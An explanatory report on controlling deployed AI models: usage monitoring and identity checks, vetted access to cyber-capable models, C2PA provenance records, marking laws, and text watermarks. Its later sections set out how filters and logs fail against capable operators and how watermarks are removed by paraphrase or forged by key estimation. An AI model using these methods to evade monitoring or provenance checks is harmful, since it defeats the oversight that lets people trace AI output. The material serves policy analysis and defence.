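Ansari argues that the law has not kept up with the technology here. Monitoring individual requests is more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting, and it is unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. This concern is strongest if governments make logging compulsory for everyone. It is weaker when a company chooses to join a security programme and agrees to the terms, although its employees may have little choice.

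### What bank monitoring teaches

For decades, banks have checked who their customers are, looked for unusual transactions and reported suspicious ones to the government. Ansari cites the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering, as a model for identifying AI customers.

Criminals split transactions to avoid detection, as resellers do with traffic. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so some people make several smaller ones. Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. Banks also report suspicious activity to a central government office, which can connect accounts at different banks. AI developers have no equivalent, so an attacker could ask one company's model to find a flaw and another's to write the exploit, and neither company would see the whole plan. Anthropic voluntarily shares technical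 signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

Banks' efforts to avoid money launderers have also hurt honest customers. A bank risks a large fine if it keeps a money launderer, but loses only a small customer if it wrongly closes a charity's account. Banks have therefore dropped whole groups, including charities that work in war zones and firms that send migrants' wages home. An AI company has the same incentive to reject a small foreign security firm that it can't easily check. The comparison fails on privacy, because a prompt may contain a company's source code or a person's private thoughts, while a bank transfer shows only an amount and two parties.

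### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's twenty mechanisms cover most of the tools a developer or regulator could use on a running model. The table sorts them by how close each is to commercial use.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| In commercial use (15) | Counting usage; counting reasoning and cached text separately; tracking the region that served a request; tracing requests to accounts; signing tool calls; reporting capability tests; logging sources the model retrieved; exposing its reasoning; access control; output filters; limiting where a model runs; rate limits; permissions for agents; sandboxes; off-switches |
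| Two to three years away (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active; proof that a model ran inside protected hardware |
| Five to ten years away (2) | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; hardware certificates for each answer |
| Speculative (1) | Measuring the energy each request uses |

Ansari also rated each of the 20 mechanisms against adversaries with low, medium and high resources, because a mechanism that is on sale can still fail. Ansari found 13 adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, 6 against a user with medium resources, and 3 against one with high resources, such as an intelligence service.

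The results are worse when the adversary is the organisation running the model. Nine mechanisms are adequate against a weak operator but only two against a medium one, because most of them rely on the operator to keep logs honestly or leave the filters on. Against a state, only protected hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits get even a partial rating. Rate limits get one because a state may still need a commercial platform to work at scale.

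Ansari also rates output filters inadequate against anyone with at least medium resources who retrains the model. Controls outside the model, such as closing an account, can still work after retraining as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. This supports using access control alongside filters for hosted models.

The ratings probably overstate how ready identity checks are, however. Ansari found account logins with traceable requests in commercial use, but distinguishes them from the full checks a bank makes. OpenAI's ordinary usage tiers, for instance, depend on how much a customer has paid, from $5 to $1,000. An attacker can meet that condition with a credit card. The finding that 15 mechanisms are ready therefore shows that developers can log requests and close accounts, but not that they know who their customers are.

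### Whether developers pick winners among defenders

The access programmes let private companies influence who can defend themselves well. In an early research campaign, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. A security firm with that model has a large advantage over a competitor without it.

Some of the conditions favour established firms. Anthropic requires a testing company to have a registration at least a year old, or something like an accreditation or a credited discovery, which a new company may lack. Individuals cannot apply for Anthropic's or OpenAI's offensive tier, however skilled they are. OpenAI's contract makes customers responsible for everything done with their logins, so a small consultancy might face an unlimited bill if a thief used its account. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant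 can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so it judges applicants on their importance as well as their honesty. Its large partners, which according to Axios include CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, can build the models into products they sell.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so a European power company may need that government's approval to test its own grid with this level of access. The June order had already shown that a nationality rule could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

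The argument for choosing who gets access is that somebody has to go first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, recommended giving defenders a head start even when a capability is too dangerous for general release. If access is scarce, it makes sense to begin with those whose repairs protect the most people. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the 81 flaws, and everyone who uses Firefox benefits without applying for access. Anthropic said in June that it would prioritise infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. It later set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

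The charge of picking winners is weak for basic defence, because individuals can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and the products that return only a patch give some of the benefit to companies that would never pass a stricter check. The charge is much stronger for penetration testers and security vendors, who compete for clients. A delay of several months can lose them contracts, and Anthropic admits that high demand has pushed Red Team reviews beyond its two-week target.

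Vetting also gives a developer power over firms that might criticise it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's contract gives it similarly broad rights. A researcher who depends on this access may hesitate to publish an embarrassing flaw in the developer's products. Written reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company would reduce this problem without weakening the checks.

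## Signed provenance records and the legal duty to mark AI content

Usage logs link requests to accounts, but an investigator who finds a fake picture on social media first has to work out which company's logs to search. A mark on the picture can identify the company. Marks also let viewers know that AI made or altered what they are looking at. China, India, California and the EU now require AI companies to add them.

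### Three ways to trace a file

A developer can attach a signed provenance record to a file, hide a watermark in the content, or store a fingerprint of everything its model generates. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), compares the three methods for images, audio and video.

A provenance record is stored in the same file as the content. It can include details such as which tool made a picture, when, and what edits followed. The record is easy to lose because software can delete it without changing the picture.

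A watermark is embedded in the pixels or the sound, so it survives much ordinary handling. It holds little data, and may hold only an ID number that links to a fuller record elsewhere.

To fingerprint its outputs, a developer runs each one through a formula that turns it into a short code, called a hash, and stores the code without changing the file. To check a picture later, the developer computes its code and looks for a match. A hard hash finds only identical copies, while a soft hash also finds similar ones, such as copies resized or saved at lower quality. But two different pictures can share a soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person check the matches. Internet companies already use soft hashes to find known images of child sexual abuse.

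| Method | What a match shows | What the lack of a match may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | The named signer signed this exact file | Nobody attached a record, or something removed it |
| Watermark | A tool that uses this watermark probably made or edited the content, unless someone forged the mark | The tool adds no watermark, an edit destroyed it, or the checker used the wrong detector |
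| Stored fingerprint | The content closely resembles something in the developer's database | The developer's model didn't make it, the developer didn't store it, or edits changed it too much |

A file that fails all three checks may still come from an AI model, or it may be a genuine photograph, since most files online have no signed record.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin. In those, either the file contained a signed record that matched it, or the record was missing but a watermark led to a stored copy that matched. A fingerprint was never enough by itself. Microsoft has an interest in this ranking because it co-founded the group behind the main standard for signed records, but the reasoning is sound, since a signed record stops matching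 after any edit, while a watermark can survive one that changes a picture's meaning.

The rules are so strict that if a website compresses a picture to save space, the file no longer matches the stored record exactly, and the checker cannot reach high confidence by either route.

### How Content Credentials work

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, which calls its signed records Content Credentials. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, covers many cases, but the basic process has five steps:

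1. A camera, image generator or editing program writes a manifest, a bundle of statements about the file. These can include the tool's name, the date and whether AI made the picture.
2. The program computes a hard hash of the content and puts it in the manifest, which binds the manifest to that file.
3. The program signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
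4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside body called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the named signer.
5. The viewer's software checks that the certificate traces back to an authority on its trust list, that the signature fits the manifest, and that the hash fits the file.

If M is the content and H is the hash function, the manifest stores the hash h = H(M). The viewer's software receives a file M′, computes H(M′) and compares it with h. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so a mismatch means the content has changed since signing. A forger could put a new h in the manifest, but the old signature would then fail, and making a new signature requires a private key with a trusted certificate.

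C2PA (2025) uses the same certificate technology as secure websites and signed PDFs. A browser's padlock shows that the connection goes to the site in the address bar, but not that the site's owner is honest. Similarly, Content Credentials identify who signed them but don't show that the signer is honest.

If someone then edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program can add its own manifest and keep the earlier one, so the file builds up a history.

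### Where the record gets lost

Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded hospital using a tool that signs its outputs. They use an editing program to remove a road sign from the picture, then post the result on social media, where a journalist sees it.

The record can disappear as soon as the user saves the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Right-clicking on a video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy with no credentials. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a forum post, reports that one user found a C2PA record only in Sora downloads without a visible watermark, although OpenAI had said that all Sora videos contained the record. These were small, informal tests of one product, but they show that a company can support the standard and still hand out unsigned files.

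If the editing program doesn't support C2PA, it may drop the manifest, or keep it and save a changed picture that no longer matches the hash. In the second case, the journalist could tell that something had changed but not what. A screenshot wouldn't include the manifest at all.

Uploading does the most damage to provenance records. In 2025 the Washington Post posted an AI-made video with a C2PA record on eight major social platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open. This is good evidence that the journalist in this example would find no record to check, though one video is too few to estimate how often platforms label AI content.

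Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how often platforms label AI content. Over three weeks in 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

For a second audit in March 2026, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms:

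| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, and the three developers add marks that platforms could look for. The results are therefore probably better than they would be for AI content in general, much of which comes from tools that add no marks.

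Part of the trouble is that platforms look for different kinds of record. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* analysed the March results. It was published by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, including a widely used format for photo metadata (descriptive data stored in a file). Meta's generator used an IPTC label, which Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA records, but Pinterest picked up only OpenAI's. Engineers could fix much of this with existing technology.

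An intact record doesn't help people who check for it with the wrong tool. When The Decoder gave ChatGPT a Sora video with a C2PA record, the chatbot confidently answered that the video had none.

### Why a valid signature does not make a scene true

A signature establishes who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer's statements are correct. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA records to its Z6 III camera to protect people from falsified images, and it had this problem within days.

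Adam Horshack, who owned a Nikon Z6 III, used its multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one. The camera let him include an unsigned picture, then signed the combined image as authentic. Nikon suspended its C2PA service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). It later decided to revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

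The camera itself signed a false statement, so Horshack didn't need to break the cryptography. Nikon responded fairly quickly, which favours certificates, since an authority can revoke them when something goes wrong. But Nikon acted because Horshack published the flaw, and a propagandist would have kept it secret. Revoking every certificate also invalidated those of photographers who had used the camera honestly.

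A camera that works perfectly can still sign a misleading photograph, such as one of a fake picture on a screen or of actors staging an arrest. People can also share a real photograph of last year's flood with a caption about today's.

Young and colleagues describe a subtler trick that makes a real photograph look fake. Someone uses an AI tool to erase a leaf in one corner of an authentic picture of, for example, a police beating. The tool correctly records that AI edited the picture. A website that displays only "modified with AI" then gives the police a reason to dismiss the whole scene. If the website also displays the original and marks the edited area, viewers can see that the change was trivial.

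Someone could also do the reverse by removing the marks from an AI image and signing it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A checker would reject the image only if someone had discovered the theft and the trust list was up to date.

Where a file is signed also affects how far its signature can be trusted. A company that signs files on its own servers can guard the key and the program that writes the manifest. On an ordinary PC, the owner can alter that program and have it sign whatever they like. Phones are better protected. C2PA has introduced certificates that reflect these differences in security, but Young and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well the public will understand them. They recommend that websites show the public only high-confidence results and leave the rest to trained investigators.

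### What the laws require

The laws all put the main duty on the companies that offer AI tools, but they differ on what platforms must do and on what happens to someone who removes a mark.

| Law | Who must mark what | How robust the mark must be | What removal costs the remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers mark AI audio, images, video and text; organisations that use AI disclose deepfakes and some published text | "Robust" as far as technically feasible | Article 50 sets no penalty for removal by a private user; a provider's terms may ban it |
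| China's labelling measures | Providers add visible and hidden labels; platforms check for them; users declare AI content they post | No fixed standard; the measures encourage watermarks | Malicious removal is illegal for everyone, with penalties under other laws |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer visible ones | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible | No penalty for an ordinary user |
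| India's 2026 rules | AI tools label realistic synthetic audio and visuals and embed lasting metadata; large platforms label uploads | Permanent, as far as technically feasible | No set fine; a user may lose their account |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

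The Act gives little technical detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) supplies more. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act. It generally requires audio, images and video to carry both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. IPTC (2026) points out that C2PA is the only technology that currently meets the code's description of the signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it.

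Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text of up to 200 tokens (very roughly 150 English words) needs no mark. Stored fingerprints are optional and don't satisfy the code by themselves. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the first draft had required them "where necessary".

Signatories must also provide free detectors, although small signatories may charge heavy users. A fact-checker with a suspicious picture currently has to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must connect their watermark detectors, for example through a shared service or a readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector. Some companies already share a watermark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, named OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among Google's partners on its SynthID watermark.

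The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for AI providers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Neither X nor xAI, the companies behind Grok, is on the list, but Article 50 applies to providers whether or not they sign.

China's older rules on synthetic media required conspicuous labels on content that might mislead people. The labelling measures in force since 1 September 2025 also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content. Platforms must check for this label and sort posts into confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. The measures also ban forging labels and supplying tools to remove them.

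A user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a log of the transaction for at least six months. In effect, the user gives up some anonymity to get this copy, similar to the arrangement in the vetted cyber programmes.

California's duties for AI providers started in August 2026. Providers must put a hidden mark in AI content that gives their name, the system's version and the creation date, and must offer the public a free detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance records that follow widely adopted standards, keep them where feasible and show them to users. Websites that host AI systems for others will be barred from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. From 2028,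 makers of new cameras and phones must offer provenance records.

A 2025 draft of India's rules would have required labels on AI content to cover 10% of a picture's area or a recording's length. The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped that figure and exempt routine editing. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

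### Whether the marks can do what the laws ask

Young and colleagues conclude that some of these laws demand what is not technically feasible, and single out California's "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" requirement. Visible marks are particularly easy to remove. Sora put a logo on its videos, and Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) found that instructions for removing it had spread across YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's launch. C2PA records are also easy to remove. Hidden watermarks are harder, but Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers can still remove them.

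The words "to the extent technically feasible" in California's law spare providers from having to do the impossible, but they also make the law hard to enforce, because a provider can answer any complaint about a lost mark by arguing that nothing better exists. The EU code is more practical. It calls for companies to combine two methods, on the grounds that no single method currently meets all of Article 50's requirements.

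Requiring a public detector also helps attackers, who can change a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. The EU code lets companies restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, but gives them less freedom with pictures that the public may see. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five. Public access is still worth having, because a journalist can't use a detector that only the developer may run. But it means people should give a negative result much less weight than a positive one.

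EU law is weakest on platforms, where records are most often lost. Article 50 applies to companies that provide or use AI systems, and the code only encourages platforms and search engines to preserve the metadata. The EU's Digital Services Act makes companies reduce risks from deceptive AI content but doesn't directly require platforms to label it. An AI provider can therefore comply fully and a platform can still delete the record seconds later. China's and California's rules handle this better because they also give platforms duties, although California's platform duties haven't taken effect yet.

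California's version is also flawed. Platforms must show provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and Young and colleagues warn that this could include ordinary photo metadata with no signature. Anyone can edit that metadata to change a picture's date, so a platform that displayed it next to signed records could make a crude forgery look official. Regulators could avoid this by requiring platforms to distinguish signed from unsigned data.

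Another weakness of the EU code is that it requires a record that AI was involved but only encourages companies to include the type of edit. Someone can discredit a real photograph by making a tiny AI edit to it, and the best defence is a record of what the edit changed.

If no mark survives, investigators can try software that looks for typical signs of AI generation. Young and colleagues estimate from Microsoft's own work that good detectors may be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Other researchers found that on difficult tests, over 30% of the images that off-the-shelf detectors flagged were not AI-made. The EU code treats such detection as too immature to replace marks.

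Even a perfect mark would do little to prevent some harms. Microsoft examined 14 types of risk, including harassment, fraud and fake sexual images, and expected each marking method to bring only small benefits for some of them. A label could stop a voter from believing a fake speech, but it would do much less for someone shown in a sexualised fake, because the image can humiliate them even if every viewer knows that AI made it.

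The marks also don't normally identify the person responsible. The EU code asks companies to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the record and states that it creates no general duty to log prompts. California's hidden mark identifies the provider and the system, so tracing a user still depends on the provider's logs. China's rules require a log when a user asks for a copy without a visible label, which makes it easier for the police to trace users and riskier for a dissident to publish a satirical video.

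## Text watermarks and the tests of them

Copying a chatbot's answer into an email can leave its signed record behind, so a text watermark has to be in the words themselves. Google watermarks the text its Gemini models write, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced a similar watermark for Claude. Both depend on the randomness in how a language model picks its words.

### How a secret key can steer a word choice

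A language model writes one token at a time. For simplicity, the examples here treat every token as a whole word. At each step the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. After "The weather today was cold and", it might give "overcast" 40%, "grey" 35%, "windy" 20% and everything else 5%. A program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.40 produces "overcast", one from there to 0.75 produces "grey", and so on.

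A watermarking program calculates that number from a secret key and the last few words instead of drawing a new one at random. The results look random to anyone without the key, but a detector that has it can repeat the calculation for each word of a finished text and check whether the word choices follow the key more often than chance would explain. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi could work out afterwards how the players chose them.

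### The green-list scheme

In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. Before each new word, the program combines the key with the previous word and uses the result to shuffle the vocabulary.
2. It puts a fixed fraction of the vocabulary, γ, on a green list and the rest on a red list. The lists change whenever the previous word changes.
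3. It adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green word, then picks a word at random as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts how many of the words are green.

The model turns a word's score s into a probability with the formula

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j),

so the bonus multiplies a green word's odds against a red one by e^δ. With δ = 2, that is about 7.4. If the green words start with a quarter of the probability between them, the bonus raises their share to about 71%. If the model is 99% sure of a red word, it still picks that word about 93% of the time. This is gentle compared with banning red words, but it has a cost, because the chance of a different word has gone from 1% to 7%.

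The detector needs the key but not the model. In T words of unmarked text, about γT should be green by chance. If G words are green, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Suppose γ = 0.25 and the detector reports a mark when z reaches 4. By the usual bell-curve approximation, unmarked text gets that far about once in 30,000 tries.

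A 200-word answer should contain 50 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If it contains 110, then z = 60/6.1, or 9.8, which is well above the detector's threshold for reporting a mark.

Suppose someone rewrites the 200-word answer and 65 green words remain. The score falls to 2.4, and the detector misses the watermark. This would happen if the rewrite kept about a quarter of the original word choices, since those 50 words would still be 55% green and the other 150 would include green words only by chance. Some of the signal survives, though, so the detector could still find it in a longer text. With the same share of green words, a passage of about 530 words would reach the threshold.

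Length matters for untouched text too. A 25-word answer that is 55% green has a z of about 3.5, below the threshold of 4, and would need about 34 words to reach it. Lowering the threshold would catch more short answers, but the bell-curve approximation is least reliable for short texts. In 25 unmarked words, the exact chance of reaching z = 4 is about 1 in 4,700, several times the bell-curve estimate. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), which proposes a faster watermark, advises against testing very short texts at all.

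### Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed a way to leave them alone. For each candidate word i, the program uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r_i between 0 and 1. It then picks the word with the highest value of

r_i^(1/p_i).

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The formula gives 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the program picks "grey". Over all possible keys, it would pick "overcast" exactly 60% of the time, matching the model's probability for that word.

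The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) for the words in the text. The sum averages 1 per word in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the program tends to pick words with a high r when it marks text.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the formula with a knockout tournament. The program draws a set of candidate words from the model's own probabilities, and the same word can appear several times. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, it pairs the candidates, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and breaks ties at random.

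With four candidates, the draw might be "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy". If "overcast" scores 0 in the first round and the other two words score 1, "grey" and "windy" advance. If "grey" then scores 1 in the second round and "windy" scores 0, the model writes "grey". The detector recomputes each word's scores. They average about 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because winners tend to have high scores.

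In the version of SynthID-Text that Google calls non-distortionary, each word's chance of being chosen, averaged over keys, equals the probability the model gave it. A developer can therefore mark text without making the model favour odd words. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, says for example that the watermark would not make Claude use "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast".

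### Why code and facts carry weak marks

If the model is certain of the next word, every candidate in the tournament is the same word, so the key cannot affect the choice. Anthropic's examples are the word after "2 + 2 =" and the last word in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Much computer code is like this, since a program that uses the wrong term may not run. The mark can still affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments in the code.

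In the green-list example, if only a quarter of the words in a 200-word program were free choices, the expected z would again be about 2.4. The detector would miss the watermark even though nobody had tampered with the program.

Translation has a milder version of this problem. Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word, but the original text limits its choices. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) found that an existing method that marks whole sentences performed poorly on translations even when nobody attacked it. Another method achieved nearly perfect detection but lowered a standard score for translation quality by about 6 points, and readers could easily tell the text was marked.

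So the watermark is strongest in essays, stories and opinion pieces, and weak in the malware and technical instructions that the vetted-access programmes are meant to control.

### Removal by rewriting

Paraphrasing replaces the word choices that carry the watermark's signal. Each replacement can also obscure the signal in the words after it, because the detector uses the preceding words to work out which choices the key favoured. Translating a text into another language and back does much the same. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that SynthID-Text was vulnerable to both, and to copying marked passages into other text.

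Copying marked text into a longer document dilutes the mark, even if none of the marked words change. If someone puts the 200-word answer from the earlier example into an essay with 1,800 words of their own, the essay has about 560 green words when 500 would be expected by chance, and z is only 3.1. A detector can find the marked passage by scoring shorter stretches separately, but this means running more tests on every essay, so it needs a higher threshold to avoid extra false positives.

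More recent experiments have tried to measure how often removal works. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined whether a court could rely on three watermarks after the text had been paraphrased. *VOW* (2026) and *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested their own new schemes. The scheme in *WoE Wrote It?* uses the internal routes that text takes through certain models. *Vaporizer* (2026) compared several ways of altering text, and *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested long series of small automated edits.

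| Test | Attack | Result | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* | Paraphrase with free tools | Removed every detected mark from two green-list schemes, and 58 of 59 from SynthID-Text | Meaning kept |
| *VOW* | Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna | No scheme stayed reliably detectable; VOW's own detection rate fell below 10% | Meaning largely kept |
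| *WoE Wrote It?* | Paraphrase by a small open-weight model | Detection fell to 34.9% on one marked model and 57.0% on another | Meaning kept |
| *Vaporizer* | Automated paraphrase, the best of several attacks | Pushed SynthID-Text's score below 0.5 in 14% of samples | Best balance of removal and quality among the attacks |
| *Sandcastles in the Storm* | Hundreds of small edits | Removed 26% of marks | Success fell to 10% once people checked quality |

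The 14% and the 58 out of 59 don't contradict each other, because the two papers measured different things. *Vaporizer* counted an attack as successful only if the score fell below 0.5, which is roughly the average for unmarked text, so about half of all unmarked texts would not meet that standard. A real detector reports a watermark only when the score is well above 0.5, so an attack can defeat it without pushing the score below 0.5. Still, if the paraphrases had erased every trace of the watermark, about half of them should have scored below 0.5. The result therefore suggests that some signal often survives, though perhaps too little to use as evidence.

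The figure of 58 out of 59 is weak evidence about Gemini or Claude because the detector performed poorly to begin with. The experiment used a version of SynthID-Text from an open research toolkit rather than Google's own detector. This version found the mark in only 20% of the marked texts before anyone paraphrased them, and it also flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. The same paper cites a separate 2025 experiment that may be a fairer guide. In that experiment, SynthID-Text's detection rate fell to 49.8% after a paraphrase and 23.2% after translation.

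*Sandcastles in the Storm* is the best evidence that watermarks can survive attempts to remove them. All of its edited texts kept traces of their origin after hundreds of changes, and the software meant to reject bad edits judged quality correctly only 77% of the time. But the paper tested an attack from theoretical arguments about whether every watermark can be removed. Somebody in a hurry would instead ask another model to rewrite the whole text at once, which removes watermarks much more effectively.

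Paraphrasing also takes little computing power. *WoE Wrote It?* paraphrased text with a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good home computer, and measured how much of the meaning survived. On a scale where unrelated text scores 0 and identical text scores 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against the originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt.

Cruder methods of removing watermarks are less effective. In the *Vaporizer* tests, swapping or deleting words kept the text readable but removed few marks. Replacing words with synonyms sharply increased grammatical errors once more than 15% of the text had changed. Rewriting also works less well on translations, where automated paraphrases were often poor.

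Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, proved that one of SynthID-Text's detection methods, a simple average of the tournament scores, is vulnerable to extra rounds. They also designed an attack that exploits this. Late rounds contain less of the signal because the surviving candidates are increasingly likely to be copies of the same word, so an average that counts every round equally dilutes the stronger early rounds. The proof doesn't rule out other detectors Google DeepMind has described, which weight the rounds differently.

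In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued that anyone can remove a watermark by asking for a paraphrase from even a fairly weak model that doesn't watermark its output. For marks based on word choice, the experiments mostly support this. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark, but adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair reply if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by a second AI is still AI-generated, even though the mark is gone.

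### Forging a mark

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected answers from a watermarked model and used them to estimate which words the key favoured. Someone with that estimate can forge the watermark by choosing favoured words, or remove it by avoiding them. The researchers did both for under $50, with an average success rate of over 80%, against green-list schemes that others had considered safe.

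Robin Staab, a member of the team, told MIT Technology Review that the best watermarks of the time did not meet regulators' requirements (*It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, 2024).

ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* found that SynthID-Text was hard to spoof, though an outsider could usually tell that a model was using it. Spoofing is probably hard because a forger has to learn the scores for many rounds, and these depend on several preceding words instead of one. Resistance to spoofing is an important advantage over the older schemes, but the Zurich team tested its own methods, and someone else may find better ones.

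A dishonest person can also misuse a watermark without learning the key, by taking a genuine marked answer and changing a few words, such as by adding "not" to a sentence about a vaccine's safety. The more robust the watermark is against light editing, the more likely it is to remain detectable after the change. The detector would then correctly report that the model had been involved, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had written the false sentence.

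A watermark can also mislead people about honest work. A student who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it gets back a text in which Claude chose every word. The detector can't distinguish this from an essay that Claude invented. Proofreading causes less trouble, because most of the words are still the student's and a few corrections usually contain too little signal to detect. Anthropic says a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, so a university that treated it as proof of cheating would be going beyond what Anthropic claims.

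### Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind (2024) announced SynthID's text watermark in May 2024 and warned that SynthID was not "a silver bullet" for identifying AI content. Before publishing the method in *Nature*, the company tested it on about 20 million Gemini responses. It served some users a watermarked model and others an unmarked one, and found no statistically significant difference in how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

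Few other developers followed. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argued that watermarking would spread only if it suited the interests of the people and companies involved. A developer pays for the system and may annoy customers, while most of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and others who read the text. The EU changed these incentives by requiring every provider in its market to mark its output.

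Anthropic disclosed its watermarking plans in a help article on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), and explained the method four days later. The watermark applies worldwide, because the company did not yet have a lasting way to limit it to Europe. It contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

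By early December Anthropic had extended the mark to many older models, including Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that on six of these models the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Goedecke had pointed out that if a customer sets the randomness to zero, the model always picks its most likely word, so a watermark can't work without overriding the customer's choice.

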